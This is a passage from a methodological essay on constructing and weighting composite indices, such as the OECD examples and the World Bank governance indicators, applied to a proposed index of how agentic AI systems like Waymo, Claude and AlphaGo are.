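They received 251 replies. They also estimated weights in two other ways. One used an earlier survey of about 1,500 people to see which deprivations went with feeling cut off from society because of a lack of money. The other based the weights on government spending on each dimension, assuming that voters' preferences shape spending. The three sets of weights were similar to one another and to the experts' weights, although the results suggested changing two of the seven.

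This agreement is the best evidence here that experts can arrive at weights the public would accept. But all three methods took the same seven dimensions as given, so they could not have revealed a missing one. Deprivation is also more familiar than agenticness, since most people know what it means to lose a job but few have watched an AI system act for hours without supervision.

The mirror-image pairs in step 2 can't show whether two deprivations together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. For any two dimensions, either one person in the pair has both problems and the other has neither, or each person has one. Any extra harm from having both affects only the first kind of pair, where it can't be distinguished from a larger separate effect of each problem. This matters for agenticness because autonomy seems likely to count for more in a system that can move money or machinery,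 and a similar experiment on AI systems couldn't detect that.

A better design for agenticness is feasible. With a low and a high level on each of four dimensions, such as grades 2 and 4, there are 16 profiles and 120 pairs. In 65 of these pairs, one profile is at least as high as the other on every dimension, so comparing them gives no information about trade-offs. The other 55 would fit into four short questionnaires. In some of them, both profiles have the same level of efficacy, either high or low, so the builder could check whether respondents trade autonomy for generality at a different rate when efficacy is higher.

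The OECD notes that choice experiments need large samples, that the results depend on how the researcher frames the questions, and that the researcher must choose the form of the preference function in advance. Respondents' choices are also less meaningful when the descriptions are vague. For example, a respondent who reads "does most tasks alone" may picture a vacuum cleaner or a trading system.

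### Letting each user set the weights

The OECD's Better Life Index, a website that compares countries, lets visitors choose the weights. A visitor rates eleven topics, such as housing, health and safety, from 0 to 5, and the software divides each rating by the sum of all eleven. A visitor who rates health 5 and every other topic 1 gives health a weight of 5 ÷ 15, or one third.

The same arrangement would be easy to build for agenticness. An economist might rate generality 5, goal complexity 4, autonomy 2 and efficacy 1, while an insurer might rate efficacy 5, autonomy 4, goal complexity 2 and generality 1. With the arithmetic mean, the economist's weights put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of Waymo, 3.33 to 3.17, and the insurer's put Waymo ahead, 3.83 to 3.17. Each can see the ranking that follows from their own values without having to accept the other's.

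If users set the weights themselves, there is no longer a single ranking for a regulator to write into a rule or a journalist to report. Many users would probably leave the sliders where the builder set them, so the default positions are a set of weights like any other. Users also rate topics by name, without knowing how much the systems differ on each one or how the builder normalized the measurements.

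Scores based on different people's weights can't sensibly appear in one table. Decancq and colleagues explain that if each person's well-being is rated by that person's own weights, somebody who is better off in every respect can end up with a lower score. The same can happen with AI systems. Waymo has higher grades than AlphaGo on all four dimensions, but a user who cared only about generality would give Waymo a 2, and one who cared only about autonomy would give AlphaGo a 3. Each user's ranking is sound as long as it applies the same weights to every system, so a developer shouldn't quote its own system's score under weights it didn't apply to its rivals.

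### Benefit of the doubt

The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each system the weights that suit it best. Economists first used it to compare countries' macroeconomic performance. For each system, a computer looks for the weights that maximize

score = w_A × A + w_E × E + w_C × C + w_G × G

with no weight below zero, and on the condition that no system in the group would score more than 1 with the same weights. The attraction, according to the OECD, is that nobody can complain of unfair weights, because any others would have produced a lower score.

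Waymo scores 1 with a weight of 0.25 on autonomy, where its grade is 4, and zero on the other dimensions. No other system scores above 0.75 with those weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1 with all the weight on either goal complexity, where it ties with Waymo, or generality, where it ties with ChatGPT-3.5. ChatGPT-3.5 also scores 1 with all the weight on generality. AlphaGo's best dimension is autonomy, where its grade of 3 gives a score of 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

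Three of the four systems therefore share the top score, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at least as good as ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension and better on three. The weights also aren't unique, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1 whether the weight goes on goal complexity, generality or a mixture of the two. The OECD warns of both problems. When it applies the method to the Technology Achievement Index, Finland, the United States and Sweden all score 1.

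The usual remedy is to limit how lopsided the weights can be. The OECD describes one version, which restricts the share of the final score that each indicator can contribute. The table shows what happens to the four profiles when every dimension must contribute at least 10 or 20 per cent of a system's score.

| System | No minimum | At least 10% each | At least 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1 | 1 | 1 |
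| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| AlphaGo | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The minimum separates the weaker systems, but Waymo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still tie when it is set at 20 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that equal weighting would give. The size of the minimum is also a judgement. In a study of Flanders, Decancq and colleagues set a minimum weight of 0.05 and looked for the weights that most favoured the average respondent. Personal relationships got 0.60 and the other eight aspects of life got 0.05 each, so the minimum determined nearly everything except which aspect got the largest weight.

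The method is particularly unsuitable for a fast-moving field. A system that scores 1 can't rise, so the index doesn't reflect progress at the frontier. If a new system arrived with a grade of 5 on every dimension, and the dimensions had no minimum weight, every other system's score would become its highest grade divided by 5. Waymo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would get 0.8. ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo would tie at 0.6, although AlphaGo scored lower before and neither system had changed.

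The justification is also weaker for AI systems. For countries, the argument is that a government does best at what it considers most important, so its strengths reveal its priorities. Decancq and Lugo object that people may do well in a dimension because it is easy for them, not because they value it. AlphaGo, for example, gets a 3 for autonomy because it needs no help to choose a move in Go, not because its makers thought autonomy mattered most to agenticness. The method may still be useful as a generous screening test, because if a system scores badly even with the weights that favour it most, the choice of weights does not explain its low score.

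### The same data under different methods

The OECD applied several of these methods to the Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries. The table gives some of the resulting ranks.

| Country | Equal weights | Budget allocation | Analytic hierarchy process | Benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
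| Singapore | 8 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Norway | 12 | 13 | 16 | 5 |
| Spain | 19 | 19 | 19 | 20 |

Finland's and Spain's ranks hardly change across the weighting methods, while Norway's ranges over eleven places. Budget allocation and the analytic hierarchy process both rely on judgements of importance, but they give university enrolment weights of 0.18 and 0.25 respectively, and the Netherlands ranks three places lower under the hierarchy process. South Korea does well under the hierarchy process because exports and university enrolment get almost half of the total weight. Its range from 2nd to 6th is still narrower than the range from 5th to 16th that the OECD found by changing the aggregation rule and keeping the weights equal.

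Decancq and colleagues defined the worst-off people in their Flemish sample as those with a well-being score below 60 per cent of the median. Of the whole sample, 13.7 per cent were worst-off under at least one of the nine sets of weights, but only 1.2 per cent were worst-off under all nine. A policymaker's choice of whom to help would therefore depend heavily on the weights. Two of the nine sets produced scores with a correlation of 0.99, so adding more methods doesn't necessarily add more variety.

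The English results look more reassuring, perhaps because Watson and colleagues compared only methods that try to measure how much each deprivation matters to people. The OECD and Flemish comparisons also included methods with other aims. Methods therefore disagree partly because they are meant to measure different things, and a builder can reduce the disagreement by first deciding what the weights should represent.

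### Who should answer, and what question

For agenticness, the question "How important is autonomy?" could mean two things. Respondents might rate how far autonomy makes a system an agent, or how far it makes a system dangerous, and these ratings can differ. Someone may consider generality central to being an agent, yet worry more about a narrow system with access to a bank's payments than about a general one without it. If half of a panel answers one question and half the other, the average weights have no clear meaning.

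Watson and colleagues chose their question well. Their index exists to distribute government money, so they asked which person needed more government support rather than which was more deprived in the abstract. Similarly, a regulatory index could ask which of two AI systems needs closer oversight. A research index could give respondents the definition of agenticness and then ask which system is more agentic.

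The closest thing to an expert survey on agentic factors is OWASP's survey of AIVSS contributors, which asked them to rank ten risks rather than the ten factors in the score. OWASP doesn't say how many people responded. Its figure of 31 per cent for the spread compares only the risks' average ratings, so it doesn't show how much the experts disagreed about any one risk. OWASP calls the survey an external validation signal, which overstates its independence, since the respondents had contributed to the project.

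Respondents to the survey may also have interpreted its question differently. Untraceability and cascading failures came near the bottom. OWASP thinks respondents ranked them low because they become severe only after something else has gone wrong, rather than because they do little harm. If so, some respondents ranked risks by where trouble starts, and others perhaps by how bad it gets. Averaging their answers could not produce weights for a single purpose.

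The OECD advises that panel members should know the whole subject and not just one indicator. For example, biodiversity experts rather than ornithologists should weight a biodiversity index. It also advises that ordinary voters are the right "experts" at the top level, where the choice is between broad social goals. An agenticness index that measured a concept could rely mainly on computer scientists, philosophers and others who study agents. An index used to decide which systems need oversight should probably combine security engineers, accident investigators and insurers, who can estimate harm, with members of the public, who bear it.

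Developers know their systems best, but they also gain or lose from the weights. They could help write the descriptions of each grade and leave the weighting to others. Decancq and Lugo warn that a panel can under-represent some groups, and that even a fair selection of experts may hold different values from the population. An index builder can test for this by asking a small panel and a larger public sample the same questions.

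The questions should describe specific steps, such as "Which adds more to the need for oversight, autonomy rising from grade 2 to grade 3 or generality rising from grade 2 to grade 3, if nothing else changes?" Unlike asking which is more important, this gives a trade-off, which is what an average needs. Repeating the question for grades 4 and 5 would show whether one fixed weight can represent the respondent's view. The builder should publish every respondent's answers without names, because a ranking computed from each person's weights shows disagreements that an average would hide.

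## Components that move together, and the governance indicators

An index can fail to reflect the weights its panel agreed on. Suppose the panel wants autonomy and generality to count equally, but the builder measures generality with one test and autonomy with two that nearly always rank systems in the same order. If each test gets a third of the weight, autonomy counts about twice as much as generality. This is double counting, and as the OECD explains, when two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets both of their weights.

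When two tests are near copies, the builder can simply average them before weighting. But most components are only partly alike. For example, systems that can finish longer tasks usually handle more kinds of task as well, though not always. The builder therefore has to find out how much each component affects the scores.

### Measuring effective importance

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, distinguish a component's nominal weight, which is the number in the formula, from its effective importance, which is the share of the variation in the final scores that goes with that component. They measure effective importance as

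S = V(E(y | x)) ÷ V(y)

Here y is the index, x is one component and V is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. E(y | x) is the average index score among systems with the same value of x. To get S, the builder calculates this average for every value of x, then divides the variance of the averages by the variance of all the index scores. S is 1 when a system's score on the component determines its score on the index, and 0 when the average index score is the same for every value of the component. When the average rises in a straight line with x, S is the squared correlation between the component and the index. In other cases Paruolo and colleagues fit a curve.

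Suppose three components have equal weights and a variance of 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both. The variance of their sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9, or 4.8. The first two components each have a covariance with the sum (a measure of how much they vary together) of 1 + 0.9, so each has an effective importance of 1.9² ÷ 4.8 = 0.75. The third has an effective importance of 1² ÷ 4.8 = 0.21, less than a third that of either of the others, although all three weights are equal.

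The three figures add up to 1.71 because the first two components share most of their variation, which is counted for both. An older measure from psychological testing divides the variance without this overlap, and here it gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21. Paruolo and colleagues prefer their own measure because the older one assumes linear relationships and can be negative, which makes no sense for a share.

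| Choice of weights | Weights | Effective importance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.21 |
| Equal importance | 0.26, 0.26, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 |
| Second component left out | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.41, 0.50 |

For the three components to be equally important, the third must have 1.9 times the weight of each of the other two. The correlated pair then has about half of the total weight, almost the same as if the builder had averaged the two and treated them as one component.

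The weights give little control over how important each component is. In the last row, the second component has a weight of zero but is still 81 per cent as important as the first, because systems that do well on one also do well on the other. Suppose the panel wanted the first and third components to be equally important and the second to be a third as important. The only weights that achieve this are 1.38, −0.93 and 0.55, which are unusable because a system would lose points for doing better on the second component.

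### Six published indices

Differences in spread can distort an index even when its components are unrelated. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the variance of the publication scores is seven times that of the others, and the three are uncorrelated, publications have an effective importance of 0.78 and the other two have 0.016 each. Min–max normalization doesn't prevent this, because scores that all run from 0 to 1 can still differ in variance. If nearly every AI system got a 3 for autonomy while their time horizons ranged from minutes to days, time horizon would largely decide the ranking.

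Paruolo and colleagues then checked six real indices. In each one, they compared the weight and effective importance of the most heavily weighted component with those of every other component. For each index, the table shows the component with the largest discrepancy, which is the gap between its relative weight and its relative importance.

| Index | Component and reference | Relative weight | Relative importance | Discrepancy |
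|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Performance per academic, against articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 50% | 86% | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions, against academics' opinions | 25% | 67% | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | School enrolment, against income | 33% | 96% | 0.63 |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Life expectancy, against income | 100% | 93% | 0.07 |
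| Index of African Governance, 2008 | Human development, against rule of law | 100% | 66% | 0.34 |
| Sustainable Society Index | "Sustainable world", against sustainable use of resources | 100% | 9% | 0.91 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, all four indicators were strongly correlated with one another, at 0.70 to 0.81. Their effective importances ranged only from 0.78 to 0.84, although their weights ranged from 11 to 33 per cent. In such cases the weights are "little more than cosmetic", as Paruolo and colleagues put it. The Sustainable Society Index has the opposite problem, because some of its components are negatively correlated, with correlations as low as −0.62. Gains on one therefore tend to come with losses on another, and a component can have two-sevenths of the weight but hardly affect the result.

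The 2010 Human Development Index did best because its three dimensions have similar variances and correlations. The switch to a geometric mean doesn't explain the result, since Paruolo and colleagues recalculated the index with an arithmetic mean and found it just as balanced.

They also looked for weights that would give each component of the other five indices its stated importance. Four of the five would have needed negative weights. Positive weights worked only for the Sustainable Society Index, and they look strange. "Sustainable world" gets 0.41 and the use of resources gets 0.16, although the builders wanted the two to count equally.

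These results are a good reason to report effective importance, but a weaker reason to adjust the weights until it matches a target. In the example with three components, equalizing importance means that one point on the third component makes up for 1.9 points on the first. A panel that had deliberately chosen a one-for-one trade-off would have no reason to accept the change. If the panel had only said that the three were "equally important", the builder would need to ask whether it meant one-for-one trade-offs or equal effective importance.

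Effective importance also depends on which systems are in the group. If every system had the same grade for generality, generality would have zero effective importance, though an extra level of it would still add as much to a system's score as before. Weights that equalize importance would change with each new release, so a new system could reverse the order of two older ones.

The four profiles that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published show how far equal weights can be from equal importance. With a plain average, the effective importance is 0.98 for goal complexity, 0.96 for efficacy, 0.30 for generality and 0.27 for autonomy. Four systems are too few to generalize from, but anyone who used this average to judge which of them was most autonomous would mostly be comparing their efficacy and goal complexity, which have a correlation of 0.94 in this group.

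### Principal component analysis

Some builders base the weights on the correlations between components. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the components that varies most across the group, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is called the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many sums as components. If the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, a single number describes the data fairly well.

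In the example with three components, the first principal component is the sum of the correlated pair and accounts for 63 per cent of the variance. The independent component gets a weight of exactly zero, so an index based on the first principal component would leave out the only component that adds something new. The independent component is itself the second principal component, with 33 per cent of the variance, and the difference between the correlated two is the third, with 3 per cent.

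Principal component analysis does the opposite of correcting for double counting. It gives more weight to whatever many tests have in common, so a builder can raise a property's weight just by adding more tests of it. If an agenticness index had ten coding tests and one test of how long a system could safely run unsupervised, the first principal component would mostly reflect coding ability, even though nobody had decided that coding mattered more.

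Paruolo and colleagues similarly object that weights chosen to maximize variance don't reflect what the builder thinks the index should value, so they are hard to interpret or explain. The Product Market Regulation Index, which compares how countries regulate markets, used principal component analysis but later switched to a simpler, more transparent method. Principal component analysis is still useful before weighting, to see which measurements overlap.

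### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

The World Bank uses a more sophisticated method in its Worldwide Governance Indicators. Kaufmann, Kraay and Zoido first published them in 1999, and they now cover more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024. They rate six dimensions of governance: control of corruption, rule of law, political stability, regulatory quality, government effectiveness, and "voice and accountability", which is how far citizens can choose their government and hold it to account. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the current method, which the Bank introduced in December 2025.

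The governance indicators are based on people's perceptions, taken from 35 sources. Of these, 14 are surveys of households or firms and the rest are expert ratings. The World Bank puts each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, then averages a source's questions on the same dimension into one number, so a source doesn't gain weight by having more questions. An agenticness index could likewise average all tests of the same kind before combining them with anything else.

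The Bank then applies an unobserved components model to each dimension. This is a statistical model that treats every source as a noisy reading of something nobody can observe directly:

rating = α + β × (g + ε)

Here g is the country's true level of governance and ε is the source's error. The constants α and β adjust for the source's own scale, since one source may use all of its scale while another gives nearly everybody high marks. The model assumes that g has a variance of 1 across countries and that each source has its own error variance, σ². A source's weight is

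weight = (1 ÷ σ²) ÷ (1 + sum of 1 ÷ σ² over all sources)

Sources with smaller errors get larger weights. Since nobody knows the true level of governance, the Bank has to infer the errors from how well the sources agree. If two sources agree closely across many countries and their mistakes are unrelated, both must be fairly accurate. For sources that cover only one region, the Bank infers the errors by comparing their ratings with governance estimates based on the global sources.

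The standard deviation of a country's estimate is

1 ÷ √(1 + sum of 1 ÷ σ² over all sources)

Suppose three sources have error variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their weights are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.17. These add up to 0.83, so the estimate moves a sixth of the way towards the global average. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.41. The Bank's margin of error is 1.64 standard deviations on either side, or 0.67 here, on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5. A country with fewer sources has a wider margin, and its estimate moves further towards the average.

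The margins of error are too wide to distinguish many countries from one another. Jiang and colleagues find that just over 60 per cent of all country pairs had a statistically significant difference in 2024, with 55 per cent for political stability and 69 per cent for voice and accountability. Between 2004 and 2024, about 7 per cent of economies improved significantly and about 6 per cent declined significantly. AIVSS, the AAI-Index, the Agentic Risk Score and ARC all lack margins of error, although a published ranking of AI systems probably needs them just as much.

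The 2025 revision changed several things:

- The global average can now rise or fall. The old version fixed it at zero every year, so a country's score showed only its position relative to the others.
- Each source's α, β and σ² stay the same over time, so its weight no longer changes from year to year.
- Scores also appear on a scale from 0 to 100. The goalposts are two invented countries, one with the best possible rating from every global source and one with the worst.
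- The Bank added three sources and dropped three, two of them because a single government produced them.
- It removed 27 political indicators, for example because evidence linking them to economic outcomes was weak.
- An indicator can now count towards two dimensions instead of one.

The Bank doesn't combine the six dimensions into an overall score. Jiang and colleagues say such a score would be too broad to interpret. Many sources also feed several dimensions, so the dimensions correlate partly because they share data. This overlap would also make it hard to calculate a margin of error for the total.

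### Validity, overlap and shared mistakes

Melissa Thomas argued in 2010 that nobody had shown that the governance indicators measured what they were named for. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi replied that "construct validity", the standard she applied, was not a useful test of such indicators. Their reply is hard to accept in full, because a margin of error reflects how much the sources disagree, and it would stay small if they all measured something else, such as how rich a country looks.

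Jiang and colleagues have a better answer, at least for the use of perceptions. Corruption seldom leaves written records, and people act on what they expect from the police or the courts, whatever the law is. This is a sound reason to collect perceptions, but it also narrows the claim to perceptions of governance, and each of the Bank's six definitions now starts with the word "perceptions".

Langbein and Knack, also in 2010, used factor analysis and related methods to test whether the six indicators measure six concepts, and concluded that they appear to measure one broad concept. Jiang and colleagues agree that the six tend to rise and fall together but give reasons why distinct concepts might do so. For example, political stability makes it easier to run a government well, and regulation works better with impartial courts.

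Correlations can't settle this argument, because one underlying quality and six qualities that cause one another would produce similar numbers. They are even weaker evidence since the 2025 revision, which lets an indicator count towards two dimensions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this automatically raises the correlation between the dimensions. It is probably more useful to ask whether anyone needs to tell the six apart. An investor worried about bribery and a journalist worried about censorship would want different scores, even if the two scores matched for most countries.

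The technical objection is that sources may share errors. The weighting formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent, but experts may read the same newspapers and one another's reports. Suppose three sources each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, each gets a weight of 0.25 and the margin of error is 0.82. Now suppose the errors of the first two have a correlation of 0.8. The table shows the estimates the model would produce from a large number of countries.

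| | Sources 1 and 2 | Source 3 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error variance | 1 each | 1 | 1.17 |
| Error variance the model infers | 0.11 each | 2.6 | 0.37 |
| Resulting weight | 0.46 each | 0.02 | |

The third source is as accurate as the others but gets almost no weight, because it differs from two sources that share the same errors. The published margin of error would be less than a third of the real one.

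Kaufmann and Kraay have long argued that sources may agree closely simply because they are right. One of their tests checks whether experts agree with one another more than they agree with surveys of firms, whose errors should be different. The test is sensible, although experts and managers may follow the same news and so make similar errors. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) updates their analysis of shared errors and alternative weights.

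The Bank's precautions help a little. It leaves out Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which compiles other people's data, and any expert rating that explicitly draws on existing sources. Jiang and colleagues still accept that experts' judgements may overlap.

They also recalculated the scores leaving out one source at a time, and the new scores correlated at 0.96 to 1.00 with the published ones. With equal weights, the correlations were at least 0.97 for 2024. These tests show that no single source drives the results, but they are much less able to detect errors that the sources share. If 20 experts hold the same mistaken view, removing one of them changes almost nothing, and equal weights count the mistake 20 times. Removing all the expert ratings at once would be a harder test.

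A panel grading AI agents could easily have the same problem. If ten graders all relied on the developer's description of a system, they would probably agree closely, and the model's margin of error would be small. An eleventh grader who had watched the system work might disagree and get very little weight. A builder using this method should therefore choose graders with different sources of information and compare the groups before trusting the weights.

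### Do the dimensions of agenticness move together?

Bent claims that the components of agenticness move together and that the influence runs in both directions. A system that can handle a complicated environment can work with less supervision, and developers who want less supervision have a reason to improve how the system handles its environment. Learning and complex goals support each other in a similar way. These arguments are plausible, but Bent illustrates them with examples and doesn't measure any correlations.

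Bent's four example systems are a robot vacuum cleaner, a personal assistant based on a language model, the characters in a simulated town called Smallville, and an imaginary automated scientist. In this order, each system rates at least as high as the one before it on all five dimensions, so no positive weights could change the ranking. The ratings don't all rise together, though. The vacuum cleaner has the lowest ratings for goals, learning and its handling of the environment, but the same rating for autonomy as the assistant.

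The best measurements of how components move together come from AI benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the index places the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one numerical scale.

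The correlations partly reflect the spread of release dates. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. A benchmark that covers only recent models may agree less with the others. An index builder who wants to compare this year's systems should therefore calculate correlations among only those systems, even though the sample will be small.

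Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half of the variance, and all of its main weights are positive, so it looks like general capability. The second, which accounts for much less, gives positive weights to four benchmarks of agentic work, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

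This second component is the closest thing to evidence of a separate agentic ability, but it is weak. When Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, the second was only borderline significant. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from similar models, which probably made the data look more uniform than they are. The component may reflect only one company's priorities in 2024 and 2025.

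The same analysis shows why these weights would be a poor basis for an agenticness index. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has the largest weight in the first component, at 0.30. SWE-bench Verified, which requires a model to fix real software problems, has a weight of 0.23. Twelve benchmarks account for 80 per cent of the total weight, and they include none of the four agentic benchmarks that stand out in the second component. An index built this way would rank systems mainly by how well they do on tests in general.

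Other studies disagree about how many separate abilities AI models have. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats models as if they were people taking an intelligence test. One component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical human tests. Krakauer also cites Ilić and Gignac, who found 66 per cent across 591 models. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the single general factor that Ilić found with the three that Burnell and colleagues found: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

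Krakauer argues, from results he calls provisional, that the general factor has been breaking up. Across four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the following six months, and 64 per cent among those released since, when reasoning models arrived. If this is right, a single number describes new systems less well than old ones. But the last figure comes from only four models, and the first component would account for at least a third of the variance among four models even if their scores were random. Correlations also shrink when the best models all score near the maximum, because the remaining differences are mostly noise.

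None of these studies measures the dimensions of agenticness directly. Benchmarks test what a model can do when researchers allow it to, whereas autonomy and efficacy also depend on what its owner permits. A company may give a narrow, predictable program more freedom than a general one because it is narrow. Autonomy and generality are negatively correlated (−0.43) in the four profiles by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, largely because the Waymo car has a high grade for autonomy and a low one for generality. An index builder shouldn't assume that these two dimensions rise together just because benchmark scores do.

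### When to merge

Merging two components makes sense when they measure the same property and their scores differ mainly by chance, as with two sets of coding tasks of similar difficulty. Averaging them removes the double counting and some of the noise, and hardly anyone would want to know that a system did well on one and badly on the other.

Two different properties can also rise together, and Epoch AI describes two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at everything, so a developer can't improve one skill without improving the rest. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Merging the two properties would be safe in a deep world, but in a contingent world a developer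 with unusual priorities could break the pattern at any time. Epoch AI's past example is AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else.

For autonomy and generality, the contingent picture seems much more likely, because an owner can remove the human supervisor from a narrow system in an afternoon. Suppose the two dimensions had a correlation of 0.9 among existing systems, and an index builder merged them by taking the average. Now a company releases a trading program that is two standard deviations above the mean on autonomy and one below it on generality. If scores followed a bell curve, a gap this large would almost never occur, since it is nearly seven standard deviations of the difference between the two scores. But the correlation only describes the systems people had built so far, and the company chose to build one that departs from it. The program's merged score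 is 0.5, the same as that of a system half a standard deviation above the mean on both dimensions.

The average of two components with a correlation of 0.9 keeps 95 per cent of their combined variance. The 5 per cent it discards contains all the information about which systems are strong on one component and weak on the other. These are also the systems whose ranks depend on the weights, because a system that is equally strong on every component keeps roughly the same rank under any weights.

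Whether that 5 per cent matters depends on what the index is for. An economist tracking the general progress of AI could merge the two dimensions and lose little. A regulator deciding which systems to inspect should keep them separate, because accidents may well come from the exceptions. The regulator could also publish the difference between the two scores next to the average and sort by it, which would move the trading program from the middle of the list to the top.

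## Testing how much the construction choices matter

Whether to merge two dimensions is only one of the choices that affect a ranking, and most of them have several reasonable answers. Six choices with three reasonable options each would give 729 possible indices, of which the builder publishes one. Uncertainty analysis recomputes the index using many of the other combinations to show how much the ranks vary. Sensitivity analysis then identifies which choices cause the variation.

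### Recomputing the index

Uncertainty analysis is a short procedure.

1. List every choice that has more than one defensible answer, with the options for each. For agenticness, the list would include the dimensions, a linear or logarithmic scale for time horizons, the goalposts, the weights and the aggregation rule. It should also include the grades themselves, since another grader could differ by a point.
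2. Draw one option at random for each choice. For the weights, draw a whole set from a stated range.
3. Recompute every score and every rank.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Report each system's median rank and an interval, such as the 5th to the 95th percentile of its ranks.

A single figure for the whole ranking is the average rank shift:

average shift = (1 ÷ n) × Σ |published rank − new rank|

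Here the sum runs over all n systems. For the six countries in the earlier Technology Achievement Index table, replacing equal weights with budget allocation produces an average shift of 1.0 place. The average shift is 2.3 places with either the analytic hierarchy process or benefit of the doubt, but Norway falls four places under the first method and rises seven under the second. The builder therefore has to report the interval for each country along with the average.

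The results also depend on the list the builder made in step 1 and the probabilities the builder chose for the draws. So a system that comes first in 80 per cent of the draws doesn't necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of being the most agentic.

### Finding the choice responsible

To divide up the spread, the builder picks one result to study, such as the average shift or one system's rank, and calls it Y. The first-order index of a choice X is

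S = V(E(Y | X)) ÷ V(Y)

This is the formula for effective importance, with a construction choice in place of a component. E(Y | X) is the average of Y over all draws that share one option for X, and V is the variance. S is the share of the variance in Y that the choice explains by itself.

The total-effect index is

S_T = E(V(Y | all other choices)) ÷ V(Y)

For S_T, the builder fixes every choice except X, measures how much Y still varies, and averages the result over all settings of the other choices. S_T includes the effects that X has only in combination with other choices, so it is at least as large as S when the builder draws the choices independently.

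Suppose an index has two open choices, and these are the average rank shifts from the published version.

| | Published weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 9 |

The four shifts have a mean of 3 and a variance of 12.5. They average 1 with the published weights and 5 with equal weights. Those two averages have a variance of 4, so the weights have a first-order index of 4 ÷ 12.5, or 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.50 for the aggregation rule. The remaining 0.18 comes from the interaction between the two, so the total effect is 0.50 for the weights and 0.68 for the aggregation rule.

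Changing both choices together produces a shift of 9 places, but changing them one at a time produces shifts of only 1 and 2, so a builder who tested them separately might call the ranking stable. Many published robustness checks change one choice at a time, so they can't detect this kind of problem.

### Comparisons that no weights can reverse

If one country scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, no positive weights can reverse their order, so comparing them needs no simulation. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) applies this idea to the Human Development Index and finds that some country rankings are fully robust to changes in the weights, while others are quite fragile.

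How many pairs pass the test depends on how closely the dimensions rise and fall together. *Composite Indices*, by Foster, McGillivray and Seth, extends the analysis to the Index of Economic Freedom and the Environmental Performance Index, and links the number of robust comparisons to Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. With two dimensions and no ties, one country dominates another exactly when both dimensions rank the pair in the same order, so the share of pairs that pass is (1 + tau) ÷ 2. If the two dimensions are unrelated, tau is zero and half of the pairs pass.

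Dominance quickly becomes rare as dimensions are added. If the dimensions are unrelated, the chance that one of two countries leads on all of them is 1 in 8 with four dimensions and 1 in 32 with six. Adding dimensions to make an agenticness index more complete will usually make its ranking depend more on the weights.

Dominance is a very strict test, because it allows weights that nobody would propose, such as 99 per cent on one dimension. A later version of the work by Foster, McGillivray and Seth allows for a degree of confidence in the initial weights. The alternative weights are

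(1 − ε) × initial weights + ε × any weights at all

If ε is 0, only the initial weights count. If ε is 1, the test is dominance. For a weighted arithmetic mean, it is easy to work out the largest ε that a comparison survives. Let A be the leader's advantage on the index and B its largest deficit on any single dimension. The worst case puts all the free weight on the dimension with that deficit, so the leader stays ahead as long as

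ε < A ÷ (A + B)

This number is useful because the builder doesn't have to decide in advance how far the weights might reasonably move. A reader can see that a comparison fails at, say, 0.13 and judge whether that is worrying.

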